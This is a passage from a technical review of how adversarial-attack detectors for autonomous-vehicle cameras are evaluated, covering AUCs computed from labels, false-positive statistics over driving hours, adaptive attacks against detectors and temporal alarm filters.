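| CoRP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 0% |
| LAP4 | 0.898 | 0.59 | 10.2% | 59% |
| CyberDet | 0.975 | 0.011 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| AD² | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

CoP and CoRP look for images that do not fit the usual patterns, and LAP4 measures sharpness. CoRP flagged every clean input, although the FPR column, taken at face value, implies that it never raised a false alarm. CyberDet, which looks good on every measure in the original table, flagged about 45 of the 1,780 clean inputs. At 20 frames per second, that would be about 1,800 flagged clean frames an hour.

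AD² made no mistakes on the 4,450 test inputs, but only 1,780 of them were clean, which is too few to establish the FPR a vehicle needs. The test included no attacks beyond the three in the training data.

### When an AUC comes from labels instead of scores

The AUCs reported by Sahu and colleagues probably do not measure what an AUC normally measures. An ordinary AUC requires a score for each input. If the tester has only the final labels, alarm or no alarm, there is only one threshold, so the ROC curve has one measured point, which software joins to the corners (0,0) and (1,1) with straight lines.

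The area under those lines follows from comparing pairs. An attacked input outranks a clean one if it raises an alarm and the clean one does not, which happens in a share TPR × (1 − FPR) of pairs. If both raise an alarm or neither does, they tie, and the pair counts as half. Adding these gives

TPR × (1 − FPR) + ½ × [TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR)] = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2.

*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) derives this formula and shows that common statistics packages return the same value without a warning. In its example, the TPR is 50/85 and the FPR is 32/84, so the formula gives 0.604. One Stata command gave 0.364 for the same data because it did not count ties. Muschelli also warns that the straight lines suggest operating points that do not exist, since a detector that outputs only labels has no threshold to adjust.

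Sahu and colleagues report 20 AUCs, one for each combination of five methods and four classes, but do not explain how they calculated them. Eighteen match the formula to within rounding, but seven of these would match however they were calculated, because a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 always give an AUC of 1. Of the other 13 AUCs, 11 match. The table shows five of these 11 and the two that do not match.

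| Method and class | TPR | FPR | (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2 | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP, coloured strips | 1.0 | 0.747 | 0.6265 | 0.627 |
| LAP4, normal | 0.898 | 0.59 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| CyberDet, normal | 0.975 | 0.011 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| CyberDet, ghost objects | 0.993 | 0.016 | 0.9885 | 0.988 |
| CyberDet, coloured strips | 0.9573 | 0.0 | 0.9787 | 0.979 |
| LAP4, blur | 1.0 | 0.008 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
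| LAP4, coloured strips | 0.12 | 0.067 | 0.5265 | 0.530 |

AUCs computed from real scores would be unlikely to match so often. Sahu and colleagues probably passed the labels to their software instead of the scores, though this is an inference from the numbers. The two exceptions are small and both involve LAP4, so a rounding error or a slightly different calculation for that method could explain them.

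If these AUCs were computed from labels rather than scores, as they appear to have been, they add nothing to the TPR and FPR printed beside them. They cannot show whether CyberDet would still catch most attacks at a threshold with an FPR of 0.1%. They are also not comparable with AUCs computed from scores, which are usually higher. The detector in the ten-image example has an AUC of 0.845 from its scores, but from its labels it would get 0.80 at a threshold of 0.37 and 0.65 at 0.82.

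When half the test inputs are clean, an AUC computed from a detector's predicted labels equals its accuracy. The detector of Sterneck and colleagues that had an AUC of 0.999 and an accuracy of 50.4% would have an AUC of 0.504 if it were computed this way. A grid that mixed AUCs from labels with AUCs from scores could rank a good detector with a badly chosen threshold below a mediocre one.

### Attacks missing from the training data

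For a trained detector, the grid also needs a dimension for the training attack. The tester trains the detector on each attack in turn and tests each version on all of them. Results where the training and test attacks differ are better evidence of how the detector would handle a new attack than results where they match, which show how well it recognises an attack it was trained on.

*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports such a grid for eight attacks, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the clean and attacked classes. After training on FGSM, the detector averaged 99.25% on other attacks that follow the target model's gradient, but only 84.39% on an attack called TIPIM. Training on TIFGSM, a variant of FGSM, raised the TIPIM result to 98.12%. The choice of training attack therefore changed the score on the same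 unseen attack by almost 14 points, and a designer could not have known in advance which attack to train on.

An attack that a detector wasn't trained on can still closely resemble one that it was. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD and tests it on four other attacks. The detector's AUCs were highest for AutoAttack in most configurations and consistently high for MI-FGSM. But two of the four methods in AutoAttack are versions of PGD, and MI-FGSM also takes repeated steps along the gradient. These results are therefore little evidence of how well the detector would handle a printed patch or a blurred lens.

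The description of a test can also overstate what was tested. *FeatureLens* describes its 16 combinations as having different attacks in training and testing. Four attacks make only 12 such combinations, so the other four probably use the same attack for both. If those four had an AUC of 1, the remaining 12 would average 99.23%, compared with 99.42% for all 16. The difference is small, but it increases the shortfall from a perfect AUC by a third.

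*NeuroTrace* (2026) more carefully evaluates its detector, which examines the target model's internal activity. One test trains a single detector on a mixture of attacks and measures the results for each attack separately. The paper states that this test does not cover unseen attacks. Another test trains on attacks that use the target model's internal details and tests on attacks that do not, then swaps the two groups. Holding out a whole family of attacks is stricter than holding out one attack while similar ones stay in the training data.

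Sahu and colleagues could run a similar test with the data they already have by training AD² on two of their attacks and testing it on the third. The result might be much worse than the perfect score. In their check without any training on attacks, blurred images partly stood out from clean ones, but images with ghost objects or coloured strips lay among the clean ones.

Even a strict test covers only attacks that the researchers thought of. In *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) studied programs that learn what normal data look like and flag everything else. They concluded that such programs can be compared only with representative examples of the anomalies. They called this result disturbing because it suggests that many tasks call for learning from a few labelled examples instead. Comparing attack detectors for vehicles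 also requires representative attacks. A grid can rank detectors for PGD, patches and blur, but the ranking applies to a new attack only to the extent that the attack resembles one in the grid.

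## How much clean driving does it take to establish a low false positive rate?

The amount of clean driving data used to set a threshold limits how reliable that threshold is. With n clean frames, the smallest nonzero FPR a test can measure is 1/n. In the 200 KITTI images that Klingner and colleagues used, an FPR of 5% is ten flagged images, 1% is two, and 0.5% is one. In the 1,000 clean images that Chen and colleagues used, 0.1% is one. Both sets are far smaller than the 71,999 frames needed to set a threshold for one false flag an hour.

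### What zero false alarms proves

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test can still have an FPR above zero. If its true FPR is p and the frames are independent, the chance of no alarms in n frames is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest FPR that the test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A detector with an FPR above 3/n would have raised at least one alarm in more than 95% of such tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. They credit it to Hanley and apply it when n is above 30.

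The AD² detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 benign inputs, so its FPR could still be as high as 0.17%, or about 120 flagged clean frames an hour at 20 frames per second. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises the upper limit to 3.7/n, or about 150 frames an hour.

Even this may be too generous, because the 1,780 inputs probably come from far fewer moments of driving. Sahu and colleagues took pairs of successive frames at one-second intervals and attacked the first frame, the second, both or neither. With three attacks, each moment can supply ten inputs. Four count as benign, namely one clean pair and three pairs with only the first frame attacked. In the other six, the second frame is attacked. The published counts exactly match 445 moments, since the 1,780 benign inputs equal 4 × 445 and the 890 inputs for each attack equal 2 × 445.

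If the set was built that way, only 445 pairs were fully clean, and the upper limit on the false positive rate in ordinary driving is 0.67%, or about 480 flagged frames an hour. Those pairs would amount to about seven minutes of driving. All the test data came from one simulated route, 1,130 metres long.

### Ten false alarms in 200 images

When a test produces false alarms, an exact binomial interval gives the range of plausible FPRs. For ten alarms in 200 independent images, the range is 2.4% to 9.0%, or roughly 1,700 to 6,500 flagged frames an hour. The lower limit is the FPR at which there would be a 2.5% chance of ten or more alarms, and the upper limit is the FPR at which there would be a 2.5% chance of ten or fewer.

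This is the Clopper-Pearson interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which covers small tests of language models, notes that this interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that, of several intervals, Wilson and Jeffreys best combined narrowness with coverage on simulated yes-or-no data. The Wilson interval for ten in 200 is 2.7% to 9.0%, so the choice of interval matters much less than the number of images. The common formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) is unsafe at low rates. If there are no alarms, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the test proved an FPR of zero.

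The exact interval also applies when a tester chooses the threshold so that ten of 200 clean scores lie beyond it. The FPR on those images is 5% by construction, but on new images from the same source it could be anywhere from 2.4% to 9.0%. The TPR is uncertain too, because a looser threshold also catches more attacks. The table shows the effect for a detector that, under the equal-spread model, has an AUC of 0.95 and a true TPR of 75% at 5% FPR and 50% at 1% FPR.

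| Clean frames | Frames beyond the threshold | Plausible true FPR | TPR over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 (5%) | 2.4% to 9.0% | 64% to 84% |
| 200 | 2 (1%) | 0.12% to 3.6% | 24% to 70% |
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 0.48% to 1.8% | 40% to 59% |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 0.81% to 1.2% | 47% to 53% |

A published TPR at 1% FPR is weak evidence of a detector's performance if the threshold was set on only 200 clean frames. Testing more attacked images does not reduce the uncertainty in the threshold, but testing too few adds a separate error. In one test, the detector of Klingner and colleagues caught 42% of 200 attacked images, and the exact confidence interval for that share is about 35% to 49% even with a perfect threshold.

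### Frames from the same drive

All these intervals assume independent frames, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a detector tends to flag them together. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms in an hour of driving, or 72,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of three falsely flagged frames an hour. But if false flags come in runs of 40, the upper limit is three runs an hour, or 120 flagged frames.

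Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. If the data consist of clips with m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between false flags within a clip, then n frames are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. A 20-second clip has 400 frames at 20 frames per second. With ρ at 0.1, it is worth about ten independent frames, and with ρ at 0.5 about two. Recording at a higher frame rate therefore adds frames but almost no information about the FPR.

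A tester can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole drives, a form of the bootstrap. From a test set of 20 drives, the tester draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the FPR over all frames in the drawn drives. The tester repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

Suppose the 200 frames with ten false alarms came from 20 drives of ten frames each, and all ten alarms occurred in one drive. A bootstrap that resamples whole drives may include that drive several times or not at all, so its interval for the FPR is 0% to 15%, compared with 2.4% to 9.0% for independent frames. Even the 15% limit is optimistic, because with one bad drive in 20, the exact binomial interval for the share of bad drives extends to 25%. If no drive has a false alarm, every resample gives an FPR of zero, so the bootstrap is useless and the tester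 has to apply the rule of three to drives or hours.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues resample this way in the 2026 revision of *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their RiskMonitor estimates whether a driving model's planned path will lead to a collision. It raises alarms from a score, as an attack detector does, and has the same statistical problem. They tested it on 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and resampled whole scenes 2,000 times.

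They also tested the monitor in a simulator, with 28,025 samples from 2,439 runs. All the runs were variations on 14 scenes, so they resampled the scenes to compute confidence intervals. For one version of the monitor, the 95% interval for the AUC was 62.5% to 87.7%. With the same driving model on nuScenes, which supplied only 4,650 usable frames but many more scenes, the interval was narrower, at 77.7% to 86.4%.

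### From frames to hours

Since frames are a poor unit, a tester can instead count separate alarms per hour of driving. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A tester who observes no false alarms therefore needs about three hours of clean driving to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per hour, and about 3,000 hours to show that it is below one per 1,000 hours.

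The required time rises with each false alarm that does occur:

| False alarms observed | Hours needed to show fewer than one an hour | Hours needed to show fewer than one per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 10,500 |

Three hours of clean driving is enough only if the detector is much better than the target. A detector that raises one false alarm every two hours meets a target of one an hour, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through three hours without an alarm. A detector that raises one every ten hours has a 74% chance.

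A detector connected to the brakes needs a far longer test. The rough estimate from the Hyundai recall was one false braking every 2,200 hours, and showing that a detector does better would take about 6,600 hours without a false alarm. Ten test cars driving eight hours a day would need nearly three months. The test must also cover the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Establishing a separate rate for rain would take just as many hours of driving in rain.

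Recordings reduce the amount of driving needed, because a tester can run each new version of a detector on the same drives. But once designers have adjusted the detector to remove the false alarms in those recordings, they need fresh drives for the final test. An operator with vehicles already on the road could run the detector and log its alarms without acting on them. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would collect 3,000 hours in three hours of driving each. Real attacks are so rare that the operator could count nearly every alarm as false.

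### Which public recordings are long enough?

Xiong and colleagues state that the nuScenes validation set, which has 50 minutes of driving, is too short to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in those 50 minutes, that would only show that its rate is below 3.6 an hour. Other public recordings are longer. The table gives the lowest rate that each could establish if the detector raised no false alarms and had not been trained on any of the data.

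| Recordings | Clean driving | Lowest rate that a test could establish |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI and Cityscapes test images | Separate images | None per hour |
| nuScenes, validation scenes | 50 minutes | 3.6 an hour |
| nuScenes, all 1,000 scenes | About 5.6 hours | One every 1.9 hours |
| comma2k19 | About 33 hours | One every 11 hours |
| BDD100K, all videos | About 1,100 hours | One every 370 hours |
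| Nvidia's Physical AI driving dataset, 2025 release | About 1,700 hours | One every 580 hours |

None of these datasets is long enough to test whether a detector meets a target of one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The larger ones are easily long enough for a target of one per hour, but most published tests of attack detectors do not attempt even that. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 still images from BDD100K, which contains 100,000 videos of about 40 seconds each. They could run their detector on those videos, leaving out any used to train their models.

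The content and format of the recordings matter as well as their total length. The comma2k19 recordings come from repeated trips along one stretch of Californian motorway, so their 33 hours contain much less variety than 33 hours on different roads. BDD100K covers many more places, but it has only one forward-facing camera, so it cannot test a detector like AD² that compares views from three cameras. Testing on short clips can also miss false alarms that develop over several minutes, for example as dirt collects on a lens.

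### How uncertain is an AUC?

An AUC also needs an interval. Hanley, to whom Eypasch and colleagues credit the rule of three, published a widely used formula with McNeil in 1982. For an AUC of A, measured on m attacked and n clean inputs, the standard error is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n).

Q₁ is the chance that two random attacked inputs both score higher than the same random clean one, and Q₂ is the chance that one random attacked input scores higher than two random clean ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), where A is the AUC, so a reader can estimate the AUC's standard error from only the AUC and the two group sizes.

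In the earlier example, with ten images of each kind and an AUC of 0.845, the standard error is 0.091. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 0.67 to 1.02. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so this symmetric range is only a rough guide for small tests or for AUCs close to 1. With 1,000 images of each kind and an AUC of 0.85, the lowest value Chen and colleagues mention, the range is about 0.83 to 0.87.

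DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published a method in 1988 that uses the actual scores instead of approximating Q₁ and Q₂. For each attacked input, the tester calculates the share of clean inputs it outranks, and for each clean input, the share of attacked inputs that outrank it. The squared standard error is the variance of the first set of shares divided by m, plus the variance of the second set divided by n. The method also gives 0.091 in the ten-image example.

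Both methods assume independent inputs. Xiong and colleagues report an AUC of 90.3% for their better monitor on one driving model, with an interval of 85.9% to 94.0% from resampling scenes. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives about 88% to 92% if the 376 positive and 4,274 negative frames are treated as independent. The interval from resampling scenes is the correct one and is almost twice as wide, so the data were only about as informative as a quarter of that many independent frames. These frames were half a second apart, and the loss of information would be greater at 20 frames per second.

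In many tests of attack detectors, the attacked images are altered copies of the clean ones, so the two sets are also dependent. A tester can preserve this dependence by resampling each clean image together with all its attacked copies, or each drive with its attacked versions.

When comparing two detectors, the method of DeLong and colleagues also accounts for both having scored the same inputs. A difficult scene tends to lower both AUCs, so their difference varies less than their separate intervals suggest. Resampling can account for this too if the tester calculates both AUCs on every resample and records the difference. On a driving model called GenAD, two versions of RiskMonitor had AUCs of 90.3% (87.3% to 92.8%) and 87.3% (83.7% to 90.4%). These intervals overlap, but the 3.0-point difference had an interval of 1.1 to 5.1, so the first version was probably better. On another driving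 model, one version of the monitor beat a simple rule by 3.8 points, but the interval ran from −2.6 to 10.0, so 150 scenes were too few to tell which was better.

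## Do the figures hold when the attacker knows about the detector?

TPR and AUC depend on which attacked inputs the tester generated, so their confidence intervals apply only if future attacks resemble those in the test. An attacker who knows about the detector will try to use attacks that don't. The FPR is more likely to hold, because it depends only on the threshold and on how clean frames score, and an attacker who wants to go unnoticed leaves clean frames alone.

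For most images, many perturbations of strength ε would mislead the target model. A standard attack such as PGD searches for one that causes a large error and ignores the detection score. An adaptive attack searches for one that misleads the model without being detected. Suppose three perturbations of an image all hide the same pedestrian, with detection scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and the detector flags scores above 0.62. PGD might return the one at 0.9, but an adaptive attacker would use the one at 0.3.

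Against an attacker who knows about the detector, the relevant TPR is the share of images for which every harmful perturbation scores above the threshold. No test can try every perturbation, so a measured TPR is an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

### Ten detectors, with and without the attacker's knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, drawn from seven papers, on handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector, a limited-knowledge attacker knows its design and training method, and a perfect-knowledge attacker has the trained detector.

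Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of the stronger ones, at an FPR of 28%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's method worked on handwritten digits because attacks usually alter the borders of those images, which are nearly always blank. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

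None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge of it. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. Attackers with limited knowledge often succeeded too. In one test, the attacker trained a substitute system on half the data while the defender trained on the other half. Attacks designed for the substitute fooled the real system 98% of the time and needed only 4% more distortion than attacks on an undefended model. A carmaker therefore can't rely on keeping its detector secret.

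A weak adaptive test can make a detector look better than it is. One detector runs the target model many times, randomly switching off different neurons, and treats disagreement between the runs as suspicious. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They worked out why, changed the attack, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack needed about five times as much distortion as an attack on the undefended model, but people still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten they tested that they had not completely broken.

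They recommend that designers show that perfect-knowledge attacks fail, and report at least the TPR at 1% FPR.

### Four more detectors at fixed false positive rates

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, tested four newer detectors that nobody had yet broken. They argued that earlier adaptive attacks often did unnecessary work, for instance by making an image look far cleaner to the detector than needed while the target model still classified it correctly. They introduced Orthogonal PGD and a simpler variant to avoid this.

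They counted an attack as successful only if the target model gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen and the detector raised no alarm. The table compares the success rates from the detectors' original papers with those of the better of the two new attacks, with ε set to 0.01 of the full pixel range.

| What the detector looks for | Success in the original paper | New attack at 5% FPR | New attack at 50% FPR |
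|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of patterns planted in the target model during training | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Unusual activity inside the target model | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Disagreement with a second model that receives a transformed image | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% |

With ε at 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, the attack success rate was 100% against all four detectors. Even at an FPR of 50%, about half the attacks or more would still succeed against three of the four, and a vehicle processing 20 frames per second would flag ten clean frames every second.

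The detector with planted patterns had an AUC of 0.994 against FGSM, a simple one-step attack. Against the adaptive attack at the same strength, its AUC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Bryniarski and colleagues give the attack's success rate at a 50% false positive rate as above 99.9% in their text and 92% in their table. With either figure, the AUC of 0.994 was almost useless for predicting how the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

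These tests show that a detector can have a near-perfect AUC against fixed attacks and still give almost no protection against an attacker who knows about it. The tests used photographs and gave the attacker full knowledge and direct control of the pixels, so they don't measure how often such an attack would work on a moving car.

### What robust detection would imply

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to every attack up to strength ε can be converted into a classifier with similar robustness up to ε/2. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it was so hard to build a classifier that gives the right answer under attack, so the proof is a reason to doubt strong claims about detectors.

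Suppose that the detector accepts a clean image, the target model labels it correctly, and no change of up to ε both misleads the model and escapes the detector. An attacker then changes the image by up to ε/2. The defender searches all images within ε/2 of the attacked one for any that the detector accepts, and uses the model's label for that image. The search will find at least one, because the clean original is within range. Any image it finds is accepted by the detector and is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the model must label it correctly.

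The search would take far too long for practical use, but it provides a check on published results. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than any yet built. It is much more likely that the 12 teams tested their detectors with attacks that were too weak than that they had unknowingly solved the harder problem.

The same proof would work for a distance estimate if "correct" meant within a set tolerance. It applies less well to blur or coloured strips, because it relies on measuring an attack by how far the altered image is from the clean one.

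Since then, researchers have trained detectors on attacks that target them. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), the attacker alters the image to increase the detector's error, and the defender adjusts the detector to reduce it. Nobody can solve either side's problem exactly, so the training relies on approximate attacks such as PGD. A detector trained this way may still miss an attack that finds more effective alterations.

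### An adaptive test of edge consistency

Klingner and colleagues tested their edge-comparing detector against an adaptive attacker, who knows how it works. The attacker tries to damage both the depth map and the segmentation while keeping the edges consistent. The table gives the TPR at 5% FPR on the 200 KITTI images.

| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on both outputs | 26% | 74% | 98% |
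| The same, with a small weight on consistency | 28% | 76% | 99% |
| The same, with a weight 100 times larger | 28% | 77% | 96% |
| PGD on the depth map only | 16% | 64% | 100% |
| Orthogonal PGD | 26% | 62% | 99% |

Adding the detector to the attacker's objective hardly changed the TPR, and the results on Cityscapes were similar. Klingner and colleagues conclude in their results that an attacker with full knowledge cannot fool the detector, but in their closing section they say only that the attacker cannot do so easily.

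At ε = 8, the TPR rose from 74% to 77% when the attack tried to avoid detection, which suggests that the attack was weak. An attacker who knows about the detector can still use any ordinary attack, so this knowledge cannot make the best available attack easier to detect. Orthogonal PGD lowered the TPR to 62% at the same ε, so the best estimate of the TPR against an informed attacker at this strength is 62% or lower.

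The rise in TPR with ε also shows that these attackers could have done better with weaker perturbations. An attacker allowed a perturbation of 16 can use one of 4 instead, which escapes detection most of the time and can still badly mislead the network. Klingner and colleagues suggest combining the detector with a network trained to resist weak perturbations, which is sensible if the detector stops strong ones.

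The way the detector finds edges may also have blocked the attack. It takes them from the final segmentation, which keeps only the most likely class for each pixel. PGD calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the detector's score, but such a change usually leaves the class the same, so the calculation doesn't show which way to change the pixels. Klingner and colleagues used the class probabilities as a substitute, so their attack optimized a different quantity from the one the detector uses. The hundredfold increase in weight changed the TPR by at most three percentage points, which suggests that the substitute did little to guide the attack.

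Such a step doesn't reliably protect a detector. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the detector of neighbouring pixels, which rounds the differences between pixels and so causes the same difficulty. They used a smooth approximation to guide the attack, which succeeded 98.8% of the time at 5% FPR. However, they had replaced the detector's final classifier with a small neural network, so they did not attack exactly the published version.

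Klingner and colleagues offer another explanation, that damaging the outputs conflicts with keeping them consistent with the image. This is plausible for the widespread damage in their tests, but some dangerous errors leave the edges intact. If the network labels a pedestrian as a pole, the outline stays the same. The detector also divides the inverse depth values by their average before it looks for edges, so an error that doubled every distance would not change the depth edges. Whether a small perturbation can produce such errors remains to be tested.

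### An adaptive test of boxes and masks

Chen and colleagues, whose detector compares boxes with masks, tested two attacks that target both models at once. The joint attack is designed only to damage both outputs, while the adaptive attack is also designed to make them agree. The table gives each model's accuracy score and the mean consistency score, which is suspicious when low.

| Images | Mean consistency | Accuracy of object detector | Accuracy of segmentation model |
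|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.91 | 29.8 | 19.8 |
| Attack on the object detector | 0.10 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Attack on the segmentation model | 0.06 | 18.2 | 0.01 |
| Joint attack | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.52 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The adaptive attack moved the consistency score about halfway back to its clean value and still removed most of both models' accuracy. A threshold of 0.5 would catch most attacks on a single model, but it would miss about half of the adaptive attacks if their scores are spread evenly around their mean.

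Chen and colleagues consider the detector effective because its AUC was still 0.95 at the strongest attack setting they show, which puts 99.5% of the weight on consistency. In the equal-spread model, a detector with that AUC catches only 3% of attacks at one false flag an hour, compared with 57% at the AUC of 0.999 that their best pairs reached against ordinary attacks. Real consistency scores may not follow this model, but a detector with an AUC of 0.95 could still catch no attacks at an FPR of 5% or below. Chen and colleagues don't report the TPR at a low FPR for the adaptive attack.

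The AUC of 0.95 may also be too high. It fell as the attack put more weight on consistency, and the attack again used a substitute for the detector's score. The substitute compared the two models' candidate objects before the models removed duplicates, whereas the detector counts matches in the final output. Chen and colleagues write that the high AUC leaves room to improve the attack. The test also seems to have used the pair with different backbones, so the result may not apply to the pairs that reached 99.9%.

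An attacker may not need to cause so much damage. Suppose the models output 10 boxes and 10 masks for a busy street, with 9 matches, for a consistency score of 0.90. If an attack removes one pedestrian from both outputs, leaving 9 boxes, 9 masks and 8 matches, the score is 16/18, or 0.89. If it removes the pedestrian only from the boxes, the score is 16/19, or 0.84. No usable threshold would separate these scores from those of clean frames.

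Chen and colleagues detected a printed stop sign that misled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A single mismatch lowers the score much more when few other objects are in view, so a test on a quiet road does not show what would happen on a busy one.

### Are physical attacks too hard to adapt?

Sahu and colleagues did not test AD² against adaptive attacks. They assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns, which are difficult to produce amid background noise. They also doubt that an attacker could do the necessary computation against a system running in real time.

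The argument is somewhat convincing. An attacker who can only shake a camera's stabiliser has far fewer options than one who can set every pixel, and may find none that both disrupts the car and avoids detection. The attacker also has little time, because a new frame arrives every 0.05 seconds, whereas Bryniarski and colleagues needed a few minutes for their attacks on CIFAR-10 and a few hours for larger photographs.

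But an attacker with a similar detector and a simulator could try many strengths and timings of blur in advance and keep the ones that work. This requires control over a few settings, not over the exact pattern in every frame. The argument about precise signals also doesn't cover the ghost objects, which are one of the three attacks in the AD² test and are purely digital.

Sahu and colleagues could measure much of this in CARLA. They could vary the strength, direction and timing of the blur within the limits of real equipment, keep the settings that disrupt driving, and report the lowest TPR among them.

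### What a test report should contain

A useful report starts by specifying whether the attacker is assumed to have the detector itself, a substitute or only the target model, how strong the perturbation may be, and how much computation the attacker may use. "White-box" is too vague on its own, because it can mean that the attacker knows everything about the target model and nothing about the detector.

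The main result is the lowest TPR among the harmful attacks at the threshold the vehicle would use. The tester should also look for signs that the attack is failing for technical reasons. One sign is that the TPR rises when the attack starts to target the detector. Another is that the TPR stays high however much the attacker is allowed to change the image, because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole image with a clean picture of an empty road.

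The report also needs to state how much harm the missed attacks do. Suppose detector A catches 700 of 1,000 attacked frames and detector B catches 900. Of the 300 frames A misses, 40 shift the estimated distance to the car ahead by more than ten metres, compared with 90 of the 100 B misses. B has the higher TPR, but it lets through more than twice as many dangerous errors.

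## Do frame-by-frame figures predict what happens to the vehicle?

TPR and FPR are calculated over individual frames, but a vehicle responds to alarms. A designer can treat every flagged frame as an alarm or add a temporal filter, which turns a series of flagged frames into one alarm. The filter affects both the number of false alarms and the kinds of attack the vehicle can detect, so two vehicles with the same detector but different filters can have very different outcomes.

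### From flagged frames to alarms

A simple filter triggers only after three flagged frames in a row. If the FPR is 5% and false flags are independent, the chance that the detector flags three particular clean frames in a row is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. At 20 frames per second, the detector flags 3,600 clean frames an hour, but the filter triggers about nine times.

False flags usually come in runs, and the filter then removes far fewer of them. Suppose that after a false flag, the detector also flags the next frame with probability q. A run lasts 1/(1 − q) frames on average, so the 3,600 flagged frames form 3,600 × (1 − q) runs. A share q² of these runs reach a third frame, which gives

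false alarms per hour = 3,600 × (1 − q) × q².

| q | Average run | Runs per hour | Alarms per hour after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1.05 frames | 3,420 | 9 |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1,800 | 450 |
| 67% | 3 frames | 1,200 | 533 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 360 | 292 |
| 97.5% | 40 frames | 90 | 86 |

The FPR is 5% in every row, but the number of alarms varies by a factor of about 60. In the last row, the filter removes only 4 of 90 runs. The FPR alone does not determine how many alarms remain, so a tester has to run the filter on continuous recordings.

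The filter can help with long attacks. If a detector catches 60% of attacked frames and its misses are independent, an attack of 40 frames contains three flagged frames in a row more than 99% of the time. For an attack of three frames, the figure is 22%. But if an attacker has found a pattern that stays below the threshold, the misses are not independent, and a longer attack is not much more likely to be detected.

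Waiting for a third flagged frame also delays the response by at least 0.1 seconds, and a car at 80 km/h travels 2.2 metres in that time. A filter that needs ten flagged frames in a row delays it by at least 0.45 seconds, in which the car travels 10 metres.

### A filter with two thresholds

LSRE, the monitor that warns when a car is about to break a social rule of the road, uses a different filter. Its scores fluctuate from frame to frame as an attack detector's do, although it does not detect attacks. A low score means danger. The warning starts when the score falls below a lower threshold and ends only when it rises above an upper one. Between the two, the warning stays on or off as it was, so a score that hovers near one threshold cannot switch it on and off repeatedly.

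Cheng and colleagues tested this on 30 minutes of normal driving in the CARLA simulator. LSRE flagged 8.29% of frames without the filter and 0.98% with it. At LSRE's ten frames per second, that is a drop from about 3,000 flagged frames an hour to 350. Those 350 frames could be one 35-second warning or hundreds of brief ones, which a passenger would experience very differently.

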